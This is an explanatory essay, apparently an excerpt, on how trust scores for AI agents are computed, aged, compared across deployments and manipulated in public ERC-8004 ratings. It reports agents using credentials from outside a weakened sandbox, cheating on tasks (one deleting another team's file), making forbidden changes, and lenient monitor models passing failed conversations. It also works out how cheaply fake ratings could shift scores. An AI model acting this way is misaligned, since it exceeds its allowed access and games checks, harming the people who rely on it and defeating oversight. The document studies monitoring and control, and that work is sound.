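Two recommendations in Hood's draft are hard to reconcile. For agents that handle transactions, issuers should refresh scores at least every five minutes. The draft also advises issuers to keep most scores within its age limits, which for payments means recalculating them about every 30 seconds. If a score is refreshed only every five minutes, a refund requested at a random moment has a 90% chance of arriving when the score is too old, and might have to wait up to four and a half minutes for a new one.

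A recent timestamp doesn't guarantee recent evidence either, because it records when the issuer calculated the score. Customers may dispute a refund weeks after the agent sends it, so an issuer could recalculate the refund agent's score twice a minute and still be measuring how it behaved last month.

Approvals can also go stale. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that receives approval for an order, which then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit. A worker program that checks only whether the order has approval would still send it.

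Shajari's solution numbers each version of the agent's authority. If an order was approved under version 41 and the current version is 42, the last checkpoint rejects the order before it reaches the market, and the agent has to apply again. Shajari tested this only in trading, with a simulated broker, and it worked. A refund that waits overnight for the bank to open would need the same protection.

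### What a new agent starts with

Hood recommends a score between 0.40 and 0.60 for a new agent, to indicate a lack of evidence. NBTP starts new agents at 0.5, or 0.65 if a verified person stands behind them, and makes their scores decay twice as fast as usual. At that rate, a score of 0.5 falls below 0.4 in under two minutes without new evidence.

NBTP's entry rules also contradict each other. A new agent spends at least two hours on probation, during which its score can't rise above its starting value, but it needs a score of at least 0.7 to leave. Taken literally, these rules would prevent any new agent from ever becoming trusted. Pelto presumably meant to lift the cap once the agent meets the other conditions, but the draft doesn't include that step.

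The starting score also affects whether an agent benefits from cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that misbehaves and can then keep its identity or return under a new one. Keeping its identity damages its reputation but preserves part of the value of its long record, while a new identity discards both the damaged reputation and the record's value. Under Hood's numbers, an agent whose score has fallen to 0.30 would gain by returning as a newcomer with 0.50, unless the shop also considers how much evidence supports each score.

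A very low starting score would remove that temptation, but honest newcomers would have trouble getting any work. *Deliberative Curation* avoids this by letting newcomers contribute on low-stakes topics before they earn the right to review others. A shop could similarly let a new agent handle only small refunds at first and raise the limit in steps.

### What an updated agent keeps

Giving the agent a new model makes its existing record harder to interpret, because the shop no longer has quite the same agent. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety to three successive generations of four open model families. Scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points between generations, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance alone. Of the 40 changes, 47.5% were declines. Qwen's truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7%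 in one update, while Gemma's score on one fairness test rose from 30.3% to 65.0%.

These were small chat models, and most of the tests were modified versions of the originals, so the 8 points may not apply to a large model working as an agent. But large models can also change a great deal. Anthropic tested how often its models used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports rates of 39% for Claude Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A trust score inherited from Mythos 5 would have been far too low for Mythos 5.2, while Qwen's old truthfulness score would have been far too high.

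*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes the strictest answer, that a change of version cancels all earlier evidence and requires a new validation. This is safe but slow. A small shop with 60 refunds a day would need five days to collect another 300, which is enough to rule out error rates above about 1% if none goes wrong. If the vendor updated the model every week, the agent would be on probation most of the time.

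A compromise is to keep some of the old evidence. Suppose the refund agent has 97 good refunds and three bad ones on record, and customers dispute three of its first ten refunds after an update. The new version's score is still 0.94 if it inherits the whole record, 0.67 if it inherits nothing, and 0.83 if the shop keeps a tenth of both *α* and *β*. The right share to keep depends on how much past updates changed the agent's behaviour, which the shop has to measure.

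*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) separates an agent's score from its permission to continue. When a user gives an agent authority, the user also sets a ceiling on it and lists the kinds of change that leave the permission in force. A change not on the list suspends the agent before its next important action, even if that action would be within the ceiling. Good performance can increase the agent's authority up to the ceiling, but only the user can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang are wary of performance evidence partly because the agent often produces it, for example by running its own tests.

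They distinguish six kinds of change, all of which could affect the refund agent:

| Kind of change | Example at the shop | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A new model version or new instructions | Test the agent again, and continue only if the permission covers this change |
| Capability | A new payment credential | Work out again what the agent can do, then reduce its authority or ask the user |
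| Delegation | A second agent takes over fraud checks | Give the second agent less authority, for that task only |
| Task | The agent moves from drafting refunds to sending them | Require a separate check before the new stage |
| Trust context | The agent saves a customer's message as a lasting rule | Record where the rule came from, and review it before large payments |
| Enforcement | Somebody changes the approval limit or the logging | Stop until someone with higher authority approves the change |

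In the fourth row, the agent's mistakes now cost money. This is easy to miss because its model, tools and score have not changed.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can lead to effects beyond the user's ceiling, as long as an outside monitor checks every important action, correctly identifies its possible effects and is beyond the agent's control. The proof doesn't cover harm below the ceiling, so an updated agent with a $250 limit could still send $249 to a thief. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often their rules would suspend agents after harmless updates.

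All of these rules depend on somebody noticing the update. Pelto acknowledges that an agent could pass NBTP's entry test with one model and then work with another, and that frequent checks only limit how long this goes undetected. If a provider changes a model without changing its name, the shop's software fingerprint would not show it, so the shop may find out only when its refunds start to look different.

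## When two scores can be compared

A payment company sends refunds for both the large retailer and the small shop. Each business runs its own refund agent and reports a trust score, which is the share of the agent's actions that a monitor did not flag. At the retailer (deployment A) the monitor flagged 20 of 10,000 actions, and at the shop (deployment B) it flagged 1 of 500:

A: 1 − 20/10,000 = 0.998

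B: 1 − 1/500 = 0.998

The payment company has to decide whether both agents should have the same spending limit. The scores are comparable if equal scores mean the same thing in both deployments, and if a higher score means a better case for reliance. For that, the two scores must

- describe the same kind of object
- measure the same property
- use the same scale, in the same direction
- come from similar tasks, with similar exposure to risk
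- rely on equally good detectors
- give signals and faults the same weights
- cover the same period
- come with a statement of their uncertainty.

A company that runs both agents could meet most of these conditions, but two separate companies usually have no reason to. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents with different owners can't count on having a common audit mechanism or reputation system. The conditions can also be partly met, so what matters is how much a mismatch could change the payment company's decision.

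### The same object and the same property

Suppose the retailer counts everything its agent does, and 9,000 of the 10,000 actions were lookups and drafts. The shop counts only refunds. If all 20 of the retailer's flags were on refunds, its agent had 20 flags in 1,000 refunds, or 2%, ten times the shop's rate. Counting the 9,000 harmless lookups and drafts hid this difference. From here on, both businesses count only refunds.

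The two monitors may still look for different things. If the retailer's monitor looks for hidden instructions in customers' messages and the shop's looks for breaches of the refund policy, the payment company has two scores labelled "trust" that measure different properties.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much this can matter. They ran models released in 2024 and 2025 on public tests of agent safety, and 18 models completed the same three. R-Judge asks a model whether recorded agent sessions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the results of its tools. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. These are four of the 18 models, with all scores turned so that higher is safer:

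| Model | R-Judge (harmless sessions recognised) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which helps a weak model. The median correlation between the tests was 0.22, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

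Tests agree better when they measure nearly the same thing. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and their scores correlated at 0.72 after adjustment for the models' general knowledge. With only 19 models from eight developers, though, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

A score can also fail to measure the property in its name. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches). In the test, 52.7% of sessions are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

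F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

A program that labels every session unsafe gets a higher F1 than five of the 21 models with valid R-Judge results, even though all five could tell safe sessions from unsafe ones to some extent. A refund monitor built this way would stop every refund. F1 also depends on the mix of cases. If 80% of sessions were unsafe, the same program would get 0.89. F1 scores that two vendors measured on different mixes are therefore not comparable. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe cases, gives this program 0.5 on any mix.

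Wang and colleagues compared tests of models, not scores from working deployments, so their results apply to the two refund agents only by inference. But if three public tests with published scoring rules can't be used interchangeably, two companies' private measures probably can't be either.

### Scales, directions and what rescaling repairs

The easiest mismatch to see is in the units. The Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft, 2026), software that developers use to control agents, has trust scores from 0 to 1000 and five tiers of behaviour. Microsoft's example code requires a score of at least 700 before one agent will deal with another. *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, a Japanese introduction to the toolkit, lists full access from 900, standard operations from 700 and restricted operations from 500, with approval required below that. It lists four "rings" rather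 than five tiers, though the rings and tiers may be separate groupings.

Other scores already described use different scales, and KYA's runs in the opposite direction. A simple formula converts them all to a scale from 0 to 100:

new score = 100 × (score − worst) / (best − worst)

KYA scores run from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), so the formula also reverses their direction. The table shows which value on each scale converts to 70.

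| Score | Scale | Better | Becomes 70 | What that value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | 0 to 1000 | Higher | 700 | The lowest "trusted" score |
| NBTP | 0 to 1 | Higher | 0.7 | The lowest "trusted" score |
| TRAP's readiness | −0.2 to 0.8 | Higher | 0.5 | The lowest score for level 3 of 0 to 5 |
| AgentAudit | 0 to 100 | Higher | 70 | None of the three capped modules failed |
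| KYA | 0 to 100 | Lower | 30 | The lowest "medium" risk |

After rescaling, all five agents score 70 out of 100. But KYA's score reflects what an agent could do with its tools and permissions, while AgentAudit's reflects how it carried out a recorded task. Microsoft's toolkit and NBTP both call an agent "trusted" from the same point on the scale, but NBTP's score measures departure from the agent's usual behaviour, and nothing in Microsoft's formula makes a 700 measure that.

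Rescaling the scores can't help the payment company compare the two refund agents. Both scores are 0.998, so any formula that takes only the score as input returns the same output for both. To find out whether the agents differ, the company needs information that the scores don't contain, such as how good the monitors are.

Ranking each agent within its own group has a similar limit. The best agent on a badly run marketplace would be in the top percentile there, even if it would be below average elsewhere.

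### Similar tasks and exposure

An agent that rarely meets a dishonest customer has few chances to pay one. Suppose for now that both monitors catch everything, and that every flag is a fraudulent claim that the agent paid:

| | A, the retailer | B, the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 10,000 | 500 |
| Fraudulent claims received | 400 | 2 |
| Fraudulent claims paid | 20 | 1 |
| Share of fraudulent claims stopped | 95% | 50% |
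| Score | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The retailer's agent appears to be much better at stopping fraud, although two claims are far too few to judge the shop's agent. If the shop's agent moved to the retailer and still paid half of the fraudulent claims, it would pay 200 instead of 20, and its score would fall to 0.98.

Differences in tasks can outweigh differences between models. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, as customer service agents in a simulated airline and a simulated online shop. Some requests broke company policy, so the agent should have refused them and changed nothing. With no extra safety checks, the agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations but only 0.8% of shop conversations. The two models differed little, at 18.0% and 20.7% for the airline and 0.8% each for the shop. Im suggests that the airline's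 tasks contain more requests that an agent has to refuse. If the score were the share of conversations without a forbidden change, the same two models would score about 0.81 at the airline and 0.99 at the shop.

One remedy is to calculate the fault rate separately for each type of request and then apply a common mix. Suppose two identical agents each make mistakes on 0.1% of ordinary claims and 5% of suspicious ones. If 2% of the claims are suspicious in one deployment and 10% in the other, the overall fault rates are

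0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.20%

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%

With a common mix of 5% suspicious claims, both agents have a rate of about 0.35%, as they should. The method requires both businesses to sort claims the same way and to have enough suspicious claims to measure a rate, which a small shop may not have.

### Equally good detectors

The scores of the two refund agents count flags, not faults. Suppose that the retailer's monitor catches 90% of faulty refunds, the shop's catches 30%, and neither ever flags a good one. The estimated true fault rate is the flag rate divided by the share of faults that the monitor catches:

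A: 0.20% / 0.9 ≈ 0.22%

B: 0.20% / 0.3 ≈ 0.67%

The shop's agent makes about three times as many faults per refund but gets the same score because its monitor misses most of them. A shop could raise its score by making its monitor worse, since a monitor that catches nothing gives every agent a perfect score.

False alarms matter too. If a monitor catches a share *d* of faults and wrongly flags a share *f* of good refunds, the estimated fault rate is

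(flag rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If the retailer's monitor wrongly flags one good refund in 1,000, the estimate falls from 0.22% to 0.11%. When faults are rare, false alarms can make up half of the flags even if the false-alarm rate is tiny.

The payment company could estimate *d* by running the same 100 known faulty refunds through both monitors. If the shop's monitor caught 30 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 21% to 40%. That uncertainty alone would put the fault rate between 0.5% and 0.94%. The planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones.

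Im's main experiment shows how much two detectors' results can differ on the same behaviour. Im tested agents in 2,160 conversations, running each of 90 tasks three times with every combination of two models and four sets of safety checks. Im scored every conversation in several ways. One method, native scoring, compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key. A working business has no answer key, so it often relies on a judging model that reads the conversation. Im's main judge was GPT-4.1 mini.

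The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed a conversation twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In almost all of the disagreements, the judge was more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed native scoring. Overall, the judge passed 96% of the conversations, while 53% passed native scoring. Two companies with identical agents could therefore report 0.96 and 0.53 if one used the judge and the other used native scoring, and the judge's consistency would make the higher score seem reliable.

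Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, without seeing the automatic results, to find out which verdicts were right. The agent had made a forbidden change in 11 of them. The table shows how many of the 11 each method passed and how many of the 55 fully correct conversations it failed.

| Method | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
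| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The judges in this table read the full conversations. Giving the stronger judge the company's policy document made it catch every forbidden change, but also made it mark most of the good conversations as failures. If a business changed only the judge's instructions in this way, its agent's score would drop sharply.

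The simple rule uses no language model. It checks whether the agent changed the database when it should not have, or failed to change it when it should have. It did well on forbidden changes, but it caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the people found something wrong with the decision to change data. In the cases it missed, the agent had often made an expected change incorrectly. The rule also requires knowing in advance whether a request should lead to a change, which the shop doesn't know when a refund request may be fraudulent.

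Im and a colleague at the same organisation produced the labels, the customers were simulated, and the agents' models are much weaker than today's best. Like the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the study supports only indirect conclusions about live deployments. Still, a live monitor often has less information than Im's judge, because it has to decide before the conversation is over.

The same detection software can work better in one deployment than in another. In one of Im's safety checks, a second model verified each change using a record that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. Results from the airline's tools exceeded that length 27.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the shop's tools. In one retail conversation, the order status began at character 950, so the verifier never received it and kept rejecting a legitimate change. TrustBench's plug-ins also let through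 more harmful actions outside their own domain.

The US standards agency NIST has studied how agents cheat in benchmarks. It describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model's behaviour, and warns that the tool may have missed some cases.

### The same weights, including for harm

Suppose both refund agents get 1.0 for following the refund policy and 0.6 for dealing with angry customers. If the retailer gives these signals weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its agent scores 0.96. If the shop weights them equally, its agent scores 0.80. The agents behave identically, so the gap comes entirely from what each business cares about. Publishing the two signals separately would let the payment company apply its own weights.

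Settings elsewhere in the software can have the same effect. When an agent tries something outside its declared plan, Microsoft's toolkit can block the action, only log it, or allow it but lower the trust score and raise an alert, depending on the policy of the company using it (Microsoft, 2026). Two companies could install the same toolkit, see the same unplanned action and end up with different scores.

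Counting faults also involves a choice of weights, because it treats every fault as equally bad. Suppose a faulty refund costs an average of $240 at the retailer, which sells kitchen appliances, and $40 at the shop, which now sells mostly spare parts. For every 1,000 refunds, the expected losses are

A: 2.22 × $240 ≈ $533

B: 6.67 × $40 ≈ $267

The two agents have equal scores, but the shop's agent has three times the fault rate and the retailer's agent costs twice as much. The right comparison depends on the decision. If the payment company covers the losses, it should use the dollar figures. If it wants to know which agent would do better on the same refunds, it should use the fault rates, after adjusting for differences in tasks.

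Harm varies widely in practice too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated 40.7% as causing no real damage, 38.1% as causing recoverable losses, 17.1% as costly to recover from and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the shares are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that two agents with the same number of faults could differ greatly in the damage they cause.

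### The same period, with stated uncertainty

Suppose the retailer's agent sends 5,000 refunds a day and the shop's sends 60. The retailer's 10,000 refunds then took two days, while the shop's 500 took more than eight. If both businesses use the same vendor, and the vendor updated the model three days ago, the retailer's score describes only the new version, but 320 of the shop's 500 refunds came from the old one. If the scores counted disputed refunds instead of flags, the shop's refunds would also have had more time to be disputed.

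The rules for ageing a score can also create a gap. In Microsoft's toolkit, a score falls over time if no positive signals arrive, so of two agents that behave equally well, the one with less work could have the lower score. Two agents with the same current score may still have different authority, because rules like TRAP also depend on how each agent reached that score.

Assuming that refunds are independent of one another, the original counts give a 95% interval for the flag rate of about 0.12% to 0.31% at the retailer and about 0.005% to 1.1% at the shop. The corresponding scores are roughly 0.997 to 0.999 for A and 0.989 to almost 1 for B. One more flagged refund would have doubled the shop's rate but raised the retailer's by a twentieth.

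Even if the monitors' catch rates of 90% and 30% are exactly right, dividing by them gives a true fault rate between 0.14% and 0.34% for the retailer and between 0.02% and 3.7% for the shop. The best estimate is that the shop's agent has three times the fault rate of the retailer's, but the evidence is also consistent with it having a lower one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.22% and 0.67%, the payment company would need to check roughly 3,500 refunds from each business with a method that catches every fault. The shop would take about 58 days to send that many.

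Comparisons between tests can be just as fragile. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to do worse at recognising harmless sessions in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

### What fixed scenarios make comparable

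A tester can meet many of these conditions by giving every model the same tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, does this for 17 benchmarks. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, so lower is better. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

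GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These numbers are far easier to compare than the two refund agents' scores because the object, property, scale, tasks and weights are the same for every model. A gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% is very likely due to the models themselves.

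Smaller gaps need more care. Even with 1,000 independent runs, the 95% interval around 0.8% would be about 0.35% to 1.6%, which includes GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%. Repeated runs of the same scenario aren't independent, so the real interval is probably wider. The date also matters. Gray Swan's launch announcement (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the models with the lowest rates, which don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least one other model or earlier result was below 0.8%.

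The tracker also shows why one benchmark can't measure safety in general. On indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. These percentages can't be compared directly with the cheating rates because they depend on the number of attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, 2.3% within 15 attacks would be about 0.16% per attack.

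Even scores from two tests of reward hacking may not be comparable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. A rate of 8% would be in the upper half of that range but near the bottom of Gray Swan's. The models and tasks both differ, so we can't tell from the ranges which test is stricter.

What the fixed scenarios leave out is the deployment. The retailer's permissions, customers and monitor aren't part of the test, and neither is the number of chances to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate very close to 0%, because agents meet such chances many times a day. Suppose two companies' agents each take 50,000 actions a day, and the cheating rates carry over to real work:

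| | Agent with GPT-6.2 Astra | Agent with Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate in the test | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Share of actions with a chance to cheat | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chances a day | 1,000 | 50 |
| Expected cheating a day | 8 times | 4 times |

The agent whose model is ten times as likely to cheat when it has the chance still cheats half as often, because its work offers so few chances. The benchmark is still the better guide for choosing a model, since either company would see less cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra if everything else stayed the same. But it can't show which of the two deployed agents is safer today. A refund agent may also have opportunities to cheat that are unlike any of the 25 scenarios.

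### Scores that stay inside one company

Many companies may say they never meant their scores to be compared. The shop might use its score only to sort its own refunds, so that a clerk reviews the lowest-scored ones first. Only the order matters for that purpose, so the shop could halve every score and the clerk would still review the same refunds. Making the score comparable with the retailer's would cost the shop money without improving the sorting.

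This reply is right only if one unchanged system scored all the refunds being compared. Suppose that between one month and the next, the shop replaces a monitor that catches 30% of faults with one that catches 90%, while its agent continues to make faults on 0.67% of refunds. The flag rate rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the agent's score falls from 0.998 to 0.994. A rule that cuts authority when the score falls could then restrict the agent because the shop bought a better monitor. Running both monitors on the same refunds for a few weeks would show how much of the fall comes from the new monitor.

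The reply also fails when an outsider relies on the score, as the payment company does, or as a stranger might with a public rating under ERC-8004. The payment company can manage without a common score, though, because it handles refunds for both businesses. It can count the disputes it receives from each over the same months, separate large refunds from small ones, and set its own limits from those figures. Dispute counts leave out faults that nobody complains about, but this is true of both deployments, and customers at the two businesses may be about equally likely to complain. The local scores are still useful for deciding which of a business's refunds to hold back. The payment company could give the shop's agent a lower limit until the shop has sent a few thousand refunds, because there is so little evidence about that agent.

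## What public ratings of agents on ERC-8004 show

The payment company can count disputes from the retailer and the shop because both are its customers. If a stranger's agent asks it for a payment, the company has no record of disputes involving that agent. ERC-8004 is meant to fill this gap with ratings that anyone can read, and researchers have used the same public data to test whether the ratings are trustworthy.

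### How the registries work

ERC-8004 runs on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep together. Anyone can add an entry for a small fee, and nobody can delete it afterwards. People and agents use a blockchain through wallets, which are accounts identified by an address instead of a name. One person can create any number of wallets.

The standard has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. An owner can sell this entry, and the old ratings stay with the number. The Reputation Registry holds feedback, and the Validation Registry is for independent checks, such as rerunning a job. The Identity and Reputation registries went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, where fees are lower. By mid-May, the Validation Registry was not running on any of the three blockchains.

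A rating consists of a number and up to two tags, such as 90 with the tag "quality". It can also link to a file with details such as proof of payment. The software rejects ratings from the agent's owner or operators, but it accepts ratings from any other wallet and allows almost any number, from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

An earlier, stricter draft by De Rossi and colleagues required scores to be between 0 and 100 and agents to authorise each reviewer. Some developers asked the team to drop both rules, arguing that authorisation discouraged feedback without stopping fake reviewers.

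The standard has no official score. Its summary function returns the mean of the ratings from whichever wallets and tags the caller selects.

### What is in the registries

Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026 (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, June 2026, revised October 2026). They found 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings.

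| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents have no link to a description, so it is unclear what the reviewers were rating. On Ethereum, the payment company would usually find no rating. OB-David reports in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of agents there had no reviewer by June 9, and that agents rarely rated one another. Agents may also deal with each other outside the blockchain, where neither study could observe them.

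Xiong and colleagues then ask whether an agent's mean rating could work as a trust signal. They set four conditions:

1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few hostile ratings cannot move the mean very far.
3. Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
4. Manipulating the mean costs more than it gains.

They conclude that the mean meets none of them.

### No common scale

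Reviewers use the number for very different things, as these five tags show:

| Tag | Blockchain | Ratings | Median | Range | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| personality | BSC | 5,309 | 70 | 65 to 95 | Score out of 100 |
| health-check | Ethereum | 13 | 4 | 3 to 4 | Score out of 5 |
| trade | Base | 2,946 | 0 | Always 0 | Yes or no |
| revenues | Base | 732 | 1,661.5 | 50 to 4,971 | Money earned |
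| review | Ethereum | 19 | 4 | 3 to 100 | Some out of 5, some out of 100 |

The payment company could ignore revenues by selecting other tags, but this doesn't help with "review", where the middle half of the ratings runs from 4 to 86. If one happy customer gives a refund agent 4 out of 5 and another gives it 86 out of 100, the mean is

(4 + 86) / 2 = 45

which looks like a poor result. With only 19 ratings, "review" shows that a single tag can mix scales, but not how often this happens. Numbers that can't be scores out of 100 are rare. On Base, 20 ratings are negative and 764 are above 100, together about 0.6% of the total.

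Some agents have ratings on more than one blockchain. If the ratings measured a stable property of the agent, agents rated highly on one blockchain should tend to be rated highly on another. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation, with values of 0.05 for the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base and 0.14 for the 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base. In the first comparison, nearly all the BSC scores were between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to correlate. In the second, with only 28 agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.49, so the result is weak evidence either way. Both comparisons also rely on the agents' own unverified claims about which entries on different blockchains are theirs.

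*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes to give each agent one combined score across all blockchains. Xiong and colleagues warn against combining scores before each blockchain's ratings are sound, because this would spread manipulation from the blockchain with the weakest ratings to the rest.

### One rating can move the mean anywhere

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and somebody adds a rating of *v*. The new mean is

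(*n* × *m* + *v*) / (*n* + 1)

To bring the mean to a target *t*, the attacker solves this for *v*:

*v* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-rated agent in the study has 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To take it to zero, the attacker needs a single rating of

1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,045

The registry would accept this number because it is well within the limit of 10³⁸. Additional honest ratings would not protect the agent, since the attacker could choose a larger number.

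If the payment company ignored everything outside 0 to 100, this attack would fail, but the attacker could send many ordinary ratings instead. Pulling the same agent's mean below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero. The median fee for one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base, so 171 ratings would cost about $9.40 on Ethereum or $0.46 on Base. Most agents' means are much easier to change because they have few ratings. On each blockchain, the typical agent needs one more rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90, and 68% to 88% of agents need five or fewer.

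If scores used the median instead of the mean, an attacker would have to send more fake ratings than there are honest ones. For the most-rated agent, that would still cost only about $4.20 on Base. An attacker doesn't need many wallets, because one wallet can rate the same agent repeatedly. Xiong and colleagues found a reviewer on Base who had rated one agent 1,181 times.

### Few ratings come with evidence of a real interaction

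Xiong and colleagues checked the file attached to each rating for proof of payment or a reference to a task. They found neither for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 100.0% on BSC and 99.3% on Base.

Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for reviewers' payments, since reviewers might have been real customers who hadn't attached evidence. They looked for any payment in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, made by the method that agents commonly use to pay for services online. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made such a payment to any recipient, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. This is strong evidence that most reviewers had not paid an agent in this way. Some could have used a free service or paid by other means, but the payment company could not confirm that.

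### Manipulation is cheap, but so are the agents

Xiong and colleagues could confidently attribute payments to some agents on Base. The median agent in this group had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the $0.0027 fee for a rating.

This comparison doesn't quite test the fourth condition, because $0.70 is the agent's total income, not the extra income from a better score. However, a better score would only have to raise that income by 0.4% for the attacker to break even, so the condition almost certainly fails, although the sums are tiny. The risk is more serious if a company uses the same ratings to approve a $240 refund, because the fee for a fake rating does not rise with the value of the payment.

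### How the study identified coordinated reviewers

A new wallet needs currency to pay its first fee. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first funds, then where that funder got its own, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same source, even when their wallets were on different blockchains. Security researchers use the term "Sybils" for multiple false identities controlled by one person.

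| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for the last row, so these shares may be off by a few points.

Sharing a source of funds doesn't prove that two reviewers are working together. Many people buy their first digital currency from an exchange, which may send funds to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. The paper excludes funds that came from programs on the blockchain, but doesn't mention excluding exchanges. A platform that gives each new customer a few cents for fees would also make its customers look coordinated.

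On Base, 669 ratings include a payment code that leads to a real transaction, nearly always a payment into the same marketplace's escrow account. Yet the method flags 92.6% of ratings with a declared proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Either coordinated groups are also paying for services, or the method flags many ratings from genuine customers.

The method can also miss coordinated reviewers because it excludes wallets funded by a program. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions.

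The evidence of coordination on BSC is strong. A single source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on BSC. Nearly three-quarters of their ratings were exactly 70, and the group submitted 6,295 ratings in its busiest 24 hours. Independent exchange customers would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

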